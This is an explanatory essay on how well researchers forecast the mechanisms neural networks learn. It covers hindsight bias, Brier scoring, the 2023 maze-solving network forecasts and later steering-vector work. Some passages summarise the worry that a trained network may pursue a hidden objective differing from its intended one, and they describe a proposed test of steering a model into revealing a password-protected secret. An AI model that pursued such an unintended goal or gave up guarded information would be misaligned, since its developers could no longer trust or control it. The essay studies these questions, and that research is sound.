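# How well researchers predict the mechanisms neural networks learn

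## What is being predicted and how a prediction is judged

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, ranging from millions in a small network to trillions in the largest. When researchers publish what they find inside a network, colleagues often say the result was to be expected, and sometimes it was. The way to find out is to have people write down, before the experiment, a prediction that it could prove wrong and how probable they think that prediction is.

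### How a network comes to have a mechanism

A developer chooses a neural network's general layout, a collection of examples and a measure of error, but doesn't write the algorithm that the trained network runs. Training starts from random weights. Each step runs the network on some of the examples, computes the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After a very large number of steps, the developer stops training and keeps the weights. The mechanism is the computation the network performs with those weights to turn an input into an output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need not understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do.

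Good performance is weak evidence about which mechanism a network has. Sharkey and colleagues point to image models that recognise elephants by texture more than by shape, and to others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. To find a network's mechanisms, researchers split it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. The splitting is hard because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are not the units of the computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) instead split up the weights of a small language model, which has 67 million of them. They looked for pieces of which only a few matter for any given input, and they started without a firm definition of "mechanism". The field has no generally accepted definition, which makes mechanisms harder to predict.

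Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input, and researchers can record all of them.

A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. If the probe works on fresh examples, the activations contain that information. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causes, so the network may still not use the information.

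Ablation means disabling a part of the network, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and seeing how the output changes. The result can depend on which parts are disabled together. If one part adds 3 to a total and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Braun and colleagues count both parts as important in this case. They call a part unnecessary only if removing it in any combination with the other unnecessary parts leaves the output unchanged.

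Patching replaces some activations with others, usually ones recorded on a different input. A researcher might run a language model on a sentence about Paris, paste in activations from a sentence about Rome, and check whether the model now names Italy as the country. If it does, the pasted activations carried the information that determined the answer.

A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. They usually obtain it by recording the activations on two texts, say an angry one and a calm one, and taking the difference.

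### Four things a person may predict

A prediction about the network that identifies fish might concern its behaviour on a new input, such as how it will label a photograph of a trout under water with no angler in sight. It might instead concern what the network represents, for example that a probe on the middle layers will detect whether the picture contains a hand. A claim about the algorithm would go further and say how the network arrives at "fish", perhaps by combining fingers with wet scales while hardly using the outline of the body. Someone could also predict the effect of an edit, for example that ablating the part that responds to fingers will halve the accuracy on fish and leave the accuracy on dogs unchanged.

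Only forecasts of representation, algorithm and edits concern the mechanism. A person can forecast behaviour well by extrapolating from past behaviour, without knowing what happens inside the network. The distinction is not sharp, because Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. A correct forecast about an input quite unlike the training examples is therefore some evidence that the forecaster understands the mechanism. But the network could label the underwater trout "not a fish" for several reasons, and a person who predicted that label may have had the wrong reason in mind.

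Forecasts of edits have the advantage that their results can be measured. Braun and colleagues used their decomposition to rewrite by hand the part of the language model that predicts emoticons, and they describe the resulting change as predictable. But they had already decomposed the model, so their success is evidence for the decomposition. Forecasts made before anyone has examined a network's internals, like those researchers recorded about a maze-solving network, instead test whether a person's general ideas about training lead to correct expectations about what training produces.

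Many arguments about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, depend on expectations of this kind. In the best-known example, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a trained network may itself contain an optimiser, an internal process that searches among possible actions or plans and picks the one that scores best by some objective. Training would have produced that objective without anyone choosing it. Because training corrects only what the network does on the training examples, an objective that recommended the same actions as the intended one there would survive, even if it recommended very different actions later. The worry depends on claims about representation and algorithm, namely that the network contains a search and that the search has a target, and behaviour in training cannot settle these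 claims. Until researchers can check them directly in the most capable systems, the case for or against the worry rests on judgements about what training tends to build. It would therefore be useful to know how reliable such judgements have been in cases where the answer is now known.

### Why memory is no substitute for a record

A researcher who has read a new result is a poor judge of whether they would have predicted it. Psychologists have documented this effect, called hindsight bias, for half a century. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event, and count more than 800 scholarly papers that feature it.

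The classic experiments date from 1975 and are reprinted in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then assigned probabilities to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. In all 24 comparisons, from six runs of the design across four events, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more probable than those who had read only the passage. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. For a British victory, the true outcome, the probability rose from 33.8% to 57.2%.

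The reported ending also changed which facts students considered relevant. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

These higher estimates may be reasonable, as Fischhoff concedes, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about Gurkhas. So in a second experiment, 80 students read the outcome and were asked to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated the reported outcome as more likely than the uninformed group did, by an average of 9.2 points, which was almost as large a gap as before. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what other, uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Unlike the first result,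 these two cast doubt on anyone who claims after an event to have foreseen it, or who says that someone else did.

People who rely on memory for their own forecasts can misremember them in the direction of what they believe happened. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students for the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as whether he would meet Mao. Later they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their numbers. For events the students believed had happened, 67% of them mostly remembered numbers that were too high after about two weeks, and 84% did after three to six months. The distortion was much weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57% mostly remembered numbers that were too low. The groups were small (23 to 41 people at the second sitting), and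 the increase over time was only borderline significant.

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested this with scientific results in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977). In three experiments, people read descriptions of how a study had worked. Some were also told the finding, while others considered it only as a possibility. Those who knew the finding thought it less surprising and more likely to be repeated if the study were run again. The difference between the groups shrank, but did not disappear, when Slovic and Fischhoff made people explain how the study could have gone the other way.

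Replications of the early work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reran Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the entry for the 1975 paper in an online atlas of replications, lists that success and two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues also reran the first of the 1977 experiments, with 608 people. FORRT's atlas entry for that work, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, reports an effect of 0.40.

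*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) found little hindsight bias about four psychology studies in both 112 online workers and 166 students. But all participants had to explain an alternative result just before giving their ratings. Munnich and colleagues suspect that this step removed the bias, which would fit what Slovic and Fischhoff found.

In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew them, yet they still remembered their expectations as closer to what had happened than they had been. This makes hindsight bias hard for researchers to correct by introspection, because a result can feel surprising even when their memory of the forecast has already shifted towards it.

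Fischhoff's essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* reports that warning people about hindsight bias hardly helps, and that arguing against the outcome helps somewhat. It also recommends going back to documents from the time, such as a notebook listing the shares an investor considered before buying the one that failed. The essay then discusses the statistician Persi Diaconis's point about a supposed psychic who never specified in advance which result would count as remarkable. Some coincidence is far more probable than any particular one named beforehand. A researcher who "expected something like this" has the same advantage, which a dated prediction with a number in it would remove.

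### Scoring a forecast

Even if a record of predictions exists, a single entry proves almost nothing about the forecaster. If someone gives an event a 7% chance and it happens, 7% may still have been a sensible estimate. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single outcome. Judging a forecaster takes a fairly large set of questions, so that luck doesn't dominate the result.

Predictions can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that of the things a person puts at 70%, about 70% happen. People are often poorly calibrated. In quiz experiments from the 1970s, when people were 90% confident in an answer, they were right only about 75% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

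The Brier score depends on both. For a question with two outcomes, the forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared difference between them, averaged over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever the results.

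Because errors are squared, a forecaster's best strategy is to state what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.40.

With several possible outcomes, the forecaster spreads 100% over them, and the score for the question is the sum of the squared differences, one for each outcome. The Gurkha war can serve as an example. The uninformed students gave, on average, 33.8% to a British victory and 21.3%, 32.3% and 12.3% to the other outcomes. Since the British won, the score is 0.662² + 0.213² + 0.323² + 0.123², or about 0.60. Putting 25% on everything would have scored 0.75. The students who had read that the British won gave 57.2%, 14.3%, 15.3% and 13.4%, which comes to about 0.245. A "forecast" collected after the event can thus look more than twice as good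 as a real one. (On a question with two outcomes the summed version gives exactly double the simple one, 0.32 in place of 0.16, so scores are comparable only if everybody has used the same formula.)

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. Suppose the answer is yes to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions about mechanisms, with 35 of those in one batch of 50 questions and 5 in the other. A forecaster who gives every question a 40% chance of a yes is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't distinguish the two batches.

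| Forecaster | First batch (35 of 50 true) | Second batch (5 of 50 true) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% on each | 40% on each | 0.24 |
| Ben | 70% on each | 10% on each | 0.15 |
| Carla | 90% on each | 30% on each | 0.19 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated because she gave every prediction a 40% chance and exactly 40% came true. But since her forecasts are all the same, nobody could use them to decide which experiment to run. Ben is just as well calibrated, and he also gives higher probabilities to the batches of predictions that come true more often. Carla distinguishes the batches as well as Ben does, but her probabilities are all 20 points too high.

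Anna's score of 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6, which anyone would get by always forecasting the overall rate. Ben and Carla both tell the batches apart, which lowers their scores by the squared distance between each batch's true rate and the overall rate, 0.3² = 0.09. Carla's miscalibration adds 0.2² = 0.04 to her score. Her problem is easier to fix than Anna's, because anyone who has seen enough of her record can subtract 20 points from her next forecast, but no such adjustment would make Anna's forecasts informative.

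## A worked case: forecasts about a maze-solving network

Around the start of March 2023, the alignment researcher Alex Turner asked readers of the forum LessWrong to predict what he and two colleagues, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, were finding inside a small neural network. The three had finished a first round of experiments but had not published any of it. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, put the questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, for anyone who might later want to say "I knew this would happen". The first results came out on 11 March. Few other forecasts about a learned mechanism have probabilities, an approximate date and a published answer to check them against.

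### The mouse and the cheese

The network plays a simple video game in which a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and a piece of cheese lies somewhere in the maze. The network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and picks one of five actions for the mouse: up, down, left, right or stay put. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a reward more likely. The network earned ten points for reaching the cheese. After 200 million training steps in 100,000 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese nearly every time.

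In all those mazes the cheese was in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so training gave the same reward to a network that heads for the cheese and to one that heads for the corner and picks up the cheese there. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead. This is a toy version of the worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a network can do well in training while pursuing a different goal from the intended one.

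The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Its output is a stack of grids, called channels, each showing where one pattern occurs. Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations.

Turner came to the experiments with shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning gives a network several separate drives, or "shards", rather than one overall objective. Each shard is stronger in situations like those where it previously led to reward. A mouse with a cheese shard and a corner shard would behave much as this one does, but so would mice with quite different internal mechanisms.

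### What the questionnaire asked

The questionnaire had 34 blanks for probabilities, and an appendix added 11 more. Between them the questions covered behaviour, representation, algorithm and edits.

Turner asked for a written description of how the mouse would behave when the cheese was outside the usual block, and of which maze features would matter. Many of the questions concerned the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. For each of ten distances listed in the appendix, such as the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the question was whether a shorter distance would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese.

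One question about representation was whether a probe halfway through the network could recover the position of the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Other questions were about whether the team could patch activations so that the mouse reached the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, while still getting to the corner nearly as often as before. Another was whether the team could send the mouse to a range of chosen squares, in at least three quarters of mazes, by changing no more than 0.01% of the activations.

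In the question closest to the theory, forecasters had to assign probabilities, summing to 100%, to three accounts of the network's goals. The network might have a single objective that it plans towards, several goals that different contexts activate, or "something else weirder".

Fifteen of the blanks concerned the value head, a second output of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Turner asked how often the network's most probable move would lead to the square with the highest estimate.

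He promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, so that respondents would not infer from the questionnaire's existence that the methods had worked. But people who have already run experiments find it hard to write questions that don't hint at the results. One item asked whether some influence on the mouse's decisions would be stored in an obviously interpretable form. Its example, a positive activation that marks where the mouse is trying to go and redirects it when changed, was almost exactly what the team soon reported.

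### The answers

Six people publicly filled in a fair number of the blanks. A seventh made separate predictions, and an eighth linked to a document. The table gives the first six people's credences, in per cent, on some of the main questions.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the cheese with over 70% accuracy | 60 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| The team will conclude there are at least two sub-policies, one for cheese and one for the corner | 65 | – | 70 | 60 | 85 | 60 |
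| Some influence on decisions is obviously interpretable | 65 | 99 or 15 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Editing 0.01% of activations is enough to redirect the mouse | 15 | 35 | 10 | 40 | 1 | 15 |
| Cheap further training makes a pure cheese-seeker | – | 0.001 | 30 | 85 | 80 | – |
| One objective / several goals / weirder | 10/40/50 | 0.5/–/99 | 10/60/30 | 10/20/70 | 80/15/5 | – |

Respondents A and B explained that they expected the mouse to go to the corner by default and to the cheese when it was close, with a fairly sharp cut-off, which A put at about five squares. C predicted, more accurately, that the mouse's chance of reaching the cheese would fall gradually the farther the cheese was from its original position at the top right.

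The forecasters also guessed at the algorithm the network uses. A suggested a procedure that divides the maze into patches, records which points on the edge of each patch connect, and merges the patches into larger ones. B suggested that signals spread outwards from the cheese and the mouse until they meet. C suggested that many simple detectors push the mouse away from one corner and pull it towards another. These were the most mechanistic predictions in the exercise. They are still untested, because the team studied how the network represents its targets and never worked out how it finds a path.

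### What the team found

The most dramatic early result came from editing the network's activations. The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, recorded the activations halfway through the network, and took the difference, a steering vector they called the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took. Across 100 mazes, the median probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, while the probability of turning towards the corner rose. Using random numbers of a similar size instead only made the mouse's movements incoherent.

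The team first thought the vector represented a general desire for cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. Grietzer then suggested that subtracting the vector hides cheese at a particular location from the mouse. In that case, a vector from one maze should also work in another maze with the cheese in the same place. It did, as long as the two cheese positions were within about two squares of each other.

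Grietzer looked through the channels that the vector affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. He and Turner found eleven such channels, out of 128, by eye. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested these channels in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. This changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure would have been zero, so they must carry a little more information.

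The team could also redirect the mouse by changing a single activation. When they set one number in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. This worked fairly reliably near the route from the starting square to the top-right corner, and less reliably farther away. Mini and colleagues measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step towards the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited the single activation and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.65 a step, a mouse follows a ten-step route without deviating only about 1% of the time, though it may wander and still arrive. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the team did not find.

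To analyse the mouse's behaviour, the team used logistic regression, a standard way of weighing several factors to predict a yes or a no. Their first analysis picked out four distances, three of which had the expected effect. The mouse was more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was closer to the top-right corner, fewer steps from the decision square, or closer to the decision square in a straight line. Contrary to the team's expectation, the mouse was also more likely to take the cheese when the decision square was farther from the top-right block (a coefficient of +1.326).

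A reader pointed out that coefficients can be misleading, and even have the wrong sign, when the factors are strongly correlated, as distances in a maze are. So Grietzer and Turner redid the analysis with thousands of random splits of the data and kept only the factors whose effect had the same sign throughout. This eliminated the puzzling fourth distance. On its own, it had predicted the mouse's choice with 70.8% accuracy, slightly worse than the 71.4% from guessing that the mouse always gets the cheese. The other three distances together reached 82.4%.

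The straight-line distance to the cheese matters more for shard theory than the other two. Mice can't walk through walls, so a mouse that only wants its reward soon should care about the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. Based on shard theory, Turner expected straight-line distance to matter too, and he had proposed the test before the project began. The first analysis supported this prediction. In the second, leaving out straight-line distance reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in a new batch of 10,000 runs it didn't reduce accuracy at all. The paper's main text still treats the effect as evidence that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it. An appendix is more cautious, which seems right because the support for shard theory's clearest advance prediction about this network is weak.

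### Marking the answers

The team published no scores, but a reader can calculate some from the findings. One question was about making the mouse reach the cheese less often. A fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is a 96% reduction, which would make the answer yes at the 50%, 70% and 90% thresholds and no at 99%. For these four thresholds, B's forecasts were 92%, 85%, 70% and 55%, D's were 85%, 80%, 66% and 60%, and E's were 90%, 80%, 50% and 25%. Their Brier scores are 0.11, 0.13 and 0.09, all much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. However, four thresholds on one quantity amount to little more than one question, and the team measured a single turn at the decision square, whereas the question was about reaching the cheese.

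Five people forecast whether the team would conclude that the network had at least two sub-policies. They gave probabilities between 60% and 85%, and the team did reach that conclusion. Their average score was 0.11. The question was partly about what the team would choose to conclude, as B noticed when answering "conclude what you want%".

The edit meant to redirect the mouse changed one of 32,768 activations, or 0.003%, well under the smallest threshold in the forecasting question. None of the six respondents had given more than a 40% chance that an edit within that threshold would work, and E had given 1%. All six were too pessimistic if the single edit counts as a success, but if "a range of maze destinations" has to include squares far from the usual route, the edit failed and E's forecast was the best. A seventh respondent made a more exact prediction, with 75% confidence, that no edit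 to under a tenth of the activations would get the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of a very large maze even a third of the time. The measurements suggest this was right, although the team never ran the test in this form.

D's answers to the appendix show how much a score can depend on the rule for resolution. D gave high probabilities (70% to 92%) to the six distances that involve the cheese, and low ones (32% to 40%) to the four between the decision square and the top right. If a distance counts as confirmed when it beats the blanket guess by itself, all six cheese distances are confirmed, the other four are not, and D scores an excellent 0.08. But the question said "controlling for the other factors on the list", and only three distances held up under those controls. On this rule D scores 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. The biggest single loss comes from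 D's most confident answer, 92% on the number of steps between the cheese and the top-right corner.

Four people gave complete answers to the remaining question, which was about goals. The table shows the score each would get under each verdict, with an even three-way split for comparison.

| Credences (one objective / several goals / weirder) | If "several goals" is right | If "weirder" is right | If "one objective" is right |
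|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10/40/50 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| C: 10/60/30 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| D: 10/20/70 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 1.34 |
| E: 80/15/5 | 1.37 | 1.57 | 0.07 |
| Even split | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". If they are right, C wins easily and D does far worse than the even split. If the answer is "weirder", D wins and C does worse than the even split. A hedged, and beats the even split either way. Averaging the credences of A, C and D gives exactly A's. B gave 99% to "weirder" but declined to put a number on "several goals", because it depended on the definition. If B's leftover half a per cent goes to "several goals", B scores practically zero if that is the answer and 1.97 out of a maximum of 2 if the answer is "weirder".

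The team's verdict has reasonable support. A few features of the maze predict which way the mouse will go, and the team could weaken the pull of the cheese without changing the pull of the corner. They later found a second vector that strengthens the pull of the corner, and the two edits can work together. But other evidence supports "weirder". In some mazes the mouse settles in a spot that is neither the cheese nor the corner, and the team admitted that they had dismissed these cases as exceptions for a while because they expected two goals. They also couldn't explain why subtracting the cheese vector has a strong effect while adding it has almost none.

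Even the "one objective" hypothesis has not been fully ruled out. In their second analysis, Grietzer and Turner sketched a single objective that might produce the same choices: some value for being near the top right, a fixed bonus for the cheese, and a preference for getting both sooner. They doubted it would fit but thought it deserved a fair test.

So the ranking of the forecasters depends on who adjudicates. Here the people who wrote the options also judged the answers, and one option was the theory they favoured, so knowing what Turner believed would have helped a forecaster score well on this question. This isn't evidence of bad faith. Turner had asked for predictions to guard against fooling himself, and the team published results that didn't suit it.

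### Loose ends

Turner told respondents that the team would post its own answers to the questionnaire in a retrospective, but none of the later posts that link to it is that retrospective. When the first results came out, the team said only that "recent predictors" had also expected the network not to have a single goal.

At least 18 of the 34 blanks remain open because Mini and colleagues report nothing on the accuracy of probes, on further training or on the value head, although the team said in March 2023 that it had work on probes and the value head to release. Respondents disagreed most about one of these open questions, whether the team could easily turn the network into a pure cheese-seeker with less than a tenth of the original computing power. B put the probability at 0.001% and D at 85%, so one of them was badly wrong. Running the experiment would have taken little computing power.

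The respondents were volunteers, and there were too few of them to support any general claim about forecasters. Two of the four complete answers on goals may also not be true forecasts. A had talked to the team "a bit" about its results and tried to answer as if this had not happened, but Fischhoff's students failed when he asked them to do the same. E had recently been studying a related network, trained on a different game, and may have answered after the results were out. The team's remark about what recent predictors had expected suggests this, since it would be odd if E's answer of 80% for a single objective had already been submitted. On the other hand, someone who had read the results would be unlikely to choose 80/15/5.

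### The team's own bets

The members of the team also booked predictions for themselves as they went along, and some of these have clear outcomes.

After the cheese vector, a colleague objected that if such edits were a general phenomenon, there ought to be more than one of them in the maze. Turner had already looked for others in January and failed. This time he thought for five minutes and came up with a recipe: take the activations on a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner, and subtract those on the same maze without the path. Turner gave 30% to the first thing he tried working, and it worked. Adding the vector drew the mouse to the corner in a range of mazes, including some where it had previously stopped short. (Subtracting it did not keep the mouse away, which he couldn't explain.)

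Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen networks, which differed in the size of the block where the cheese appeared, from one square to fifteen by fifteen. Turner had deliberately not looked at how the other fourteen responded to the cheese vector when he put an 80% probability on the method visibly working in at least seven of them. By his account, it worked in all of them except the one-square network, where the mouse never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. The two-by-two result was ambiguous and the fourteen-by-fourteen result was less clean. He judged success by eye, but the count was well above seven.

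A third forecast concerned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after the team had moved on to text. They had a steering vector, with 1,600 numbers at each position in the text, that made the model write about weddings. Turner gave a 75% chance that adding only part of it, such as the first 800 numbers, would not work. The number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as more of the vector was added, and he counted the result as a surprise. His forecast may have been better than he judged, because on five of the six test prompts, wedding words did not appear until at least 60% of the numbers were added, so using half the vector mostly did fail.

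The most consequential forecast came from the work on the cheese vector. Turner conjectured that simple vector additions like this one could "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. For instance, adding a "niceness" vector might make a language model kinder. He gave a 60% probability that such edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023 because several other vectors had failed in the maze, then raised it to 65% on 9 March after further results and after learning of related work.

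If the conjecture counts as true at its original 60% and the truncated vector counts as a failure, the four forecasts score 0.49, 0.04, 0.56 and 0.16. The average is 0.31, worse than answering 50% each time. If the truncated vector counts as a success, the average drops to 0.19. On Turner's own reading, the edits worked all four times, but he had given them slightly less than an even chance on average, so he seems to have underestimated his own methods. However, he chose which forecasts to report, and there are no recorded probabilities for the attempts that failed in January.

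The single-activation edit, which became the team's best-known result, also has no recorded forecast, so nobody can say how surprising it was. Turner had a hunch that moving the positive activations in channel 55 would move the mouse, and "in a fit of passion" he ran the test before anyone had written down a prediction.

### Steering vectors after the maze

In 2024, Turner called the conjecture "my most successful prediction ever" and recalled that he had stood by it while colleagues were incredulous. His dated entries differ slightly from that account, since for some days in March 2023 he thought it more likely false than true. To his credit, he published all three numbers, which makes the comparison possible. A single 60% forecast that comes true is also weak evidence of foresight. The fact that he thought of the idea and then tested it is better evidence of his judgement.

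Before publishing on language models, Turner put out a second set of questions. One was whether the team would claim to have found vectors for "love", "speaking French", "accepting death" and "truth-telling". Two readers gave 70% and 80% to love, and 80% and 85% to French, which both rated the most likely of the four or tied for most likely. The love vector worked. Adding the difference between "Love" and "Hate" made GPT-2 continue "I hate you because" with compliments. The team did not find a French vector in about an hour of searching, so both readers were wrong about French on the question as asked. Readers later got the model to produce French by another method, though the French was not very coherent.

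Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* and reported state-of-the-art results at turning negative text positive. In early experiments, adding a "weddings" vector made GPT-2 better at predicting sentences about weddings and left its predictions about the shipping industry practically unchanged. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text helped about as much with the wedding sentences but made the shipping predictions worse.

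The same experiments also show that the method was unreliable. "Anger" minus "Calm" produced angry text, but the same words in lower case had little effect. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not produce loving text. When the team tried to install a rule that the model would follow the word "goose" with a particular exclamation, the model produced gibberish. The team had also picked most of its published examples as the best of three.

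Steering vectors have since become a small research field. The weak form of the conjecture, that some such vectors change what language models write, is clearly true, but the vectors are less reliable than they seemed in the early examples. In comparisons published in 2025, putting an instruction in the prompt controlled language models better than adding vectors did.

Researchers later also found a geometric reason why a fixed vector may fail. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire described how the language model Llama-3.1 8B represents the days of the week as points around a circle. Suppose a researcher subtracts Monday's point from Tuesday's to get a vector meant to represent "one day later". If the seven days are evenly spaced, the direction of the step to the next day turns by about 51 degrees each day. The step from Thursday to Friday is therefore about 154 degrees from the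 step from Monday to Tuesday, so adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday would move it almost directly away from Friday.

The strong form of the conjecture is about deep changes to properties that matter for alignment, which affectionate sentences and talk of weddings can't establish. Turner described a harder test, which he credited to Tristan Hume. Researchers would tell a capable model to keep a secret unless it receives a password, confirm that it does, and then look for a vector that makes it reveal the secret in many different situations. In 2023 he gave a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months.

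## Writing questions about mechanisms that can be settled

Turner's forecast about the password includes a probability, an intervention and a deadline, so other people could almost settle it. But it doesn't specify a model, and honest readers could disagree about which teams are competent and how many situations the vector has to work in. Most guesses about mechanisms start out much vaguer, as hunches like "it plans" or "it has several goals". Someone has to turn such a hunch into a question with a resolution rule before anyone can score a forecast about it.

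### From a hunch to a claim that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and striking pictures. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Other researchers had reset all of a network's weights and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps looked sensible because they followed the edges in the image, which people also notice.

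Leavitt and Morcos then take a weak claim and strengthen it in steps. The first version is that neurons which respond to one kind of feature, such as curves, are "the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has defined "foundation". The second predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but weak, since some might arise by chance. The third predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. The last predicts that ablating curve neurons lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on combinations of neurons. If so, removing the combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons. This last version suits a forecaster best, because a single comparison can favor one hypothesis over the other.

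Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of the field, so an explanation without testable predictions doesn't qualify. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they add that a good explanation should be "hard to vary", an idea they take from David Deutsch, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit a result that contradicts it. Suppose the mouse ignores some nearby cheese. Unless the cheese shard theory specifies when the shard is active, a believer can always reply that it was inactive in that maze.

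Not all research should begin with a falsifiable claim. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for stricter statistics in the field but exempts exploratory work. But researchers testing a hunch, as the maze team did with its single-activation edit, can still write down a probability first, which takes only a minute.

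### What the rule has to fix

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about a fault inside a network needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success or failure. In practice, a question writer has to specify more than these three things.

The rule should name one particular set of trained weights, the layer, and the inputs. The inputs matter because, as *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns, swapping the examples of a concept for equivalent ones can lead researchers to a substantially different circuit (a part of the network, with its connections, that they credit with one identifiable computation).

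The rule must also name the intervention. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, identified twelve neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the twelve activations with those from a different capital question also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they apparently carried no information about a particular capital, such as Paris, even though the model's answer depended on them. A person who gave 90% to "disabling these neurons will matter" would be right or wrong depending on which of the two interventions was used.

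A threshold needs a rule for handling noise. If the question is whether accuracy will fall by at least 50%, and the measured fall is 52% give or take 5, the answer is unclear. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) based each verdict on where the confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, fell relative to the threshold.

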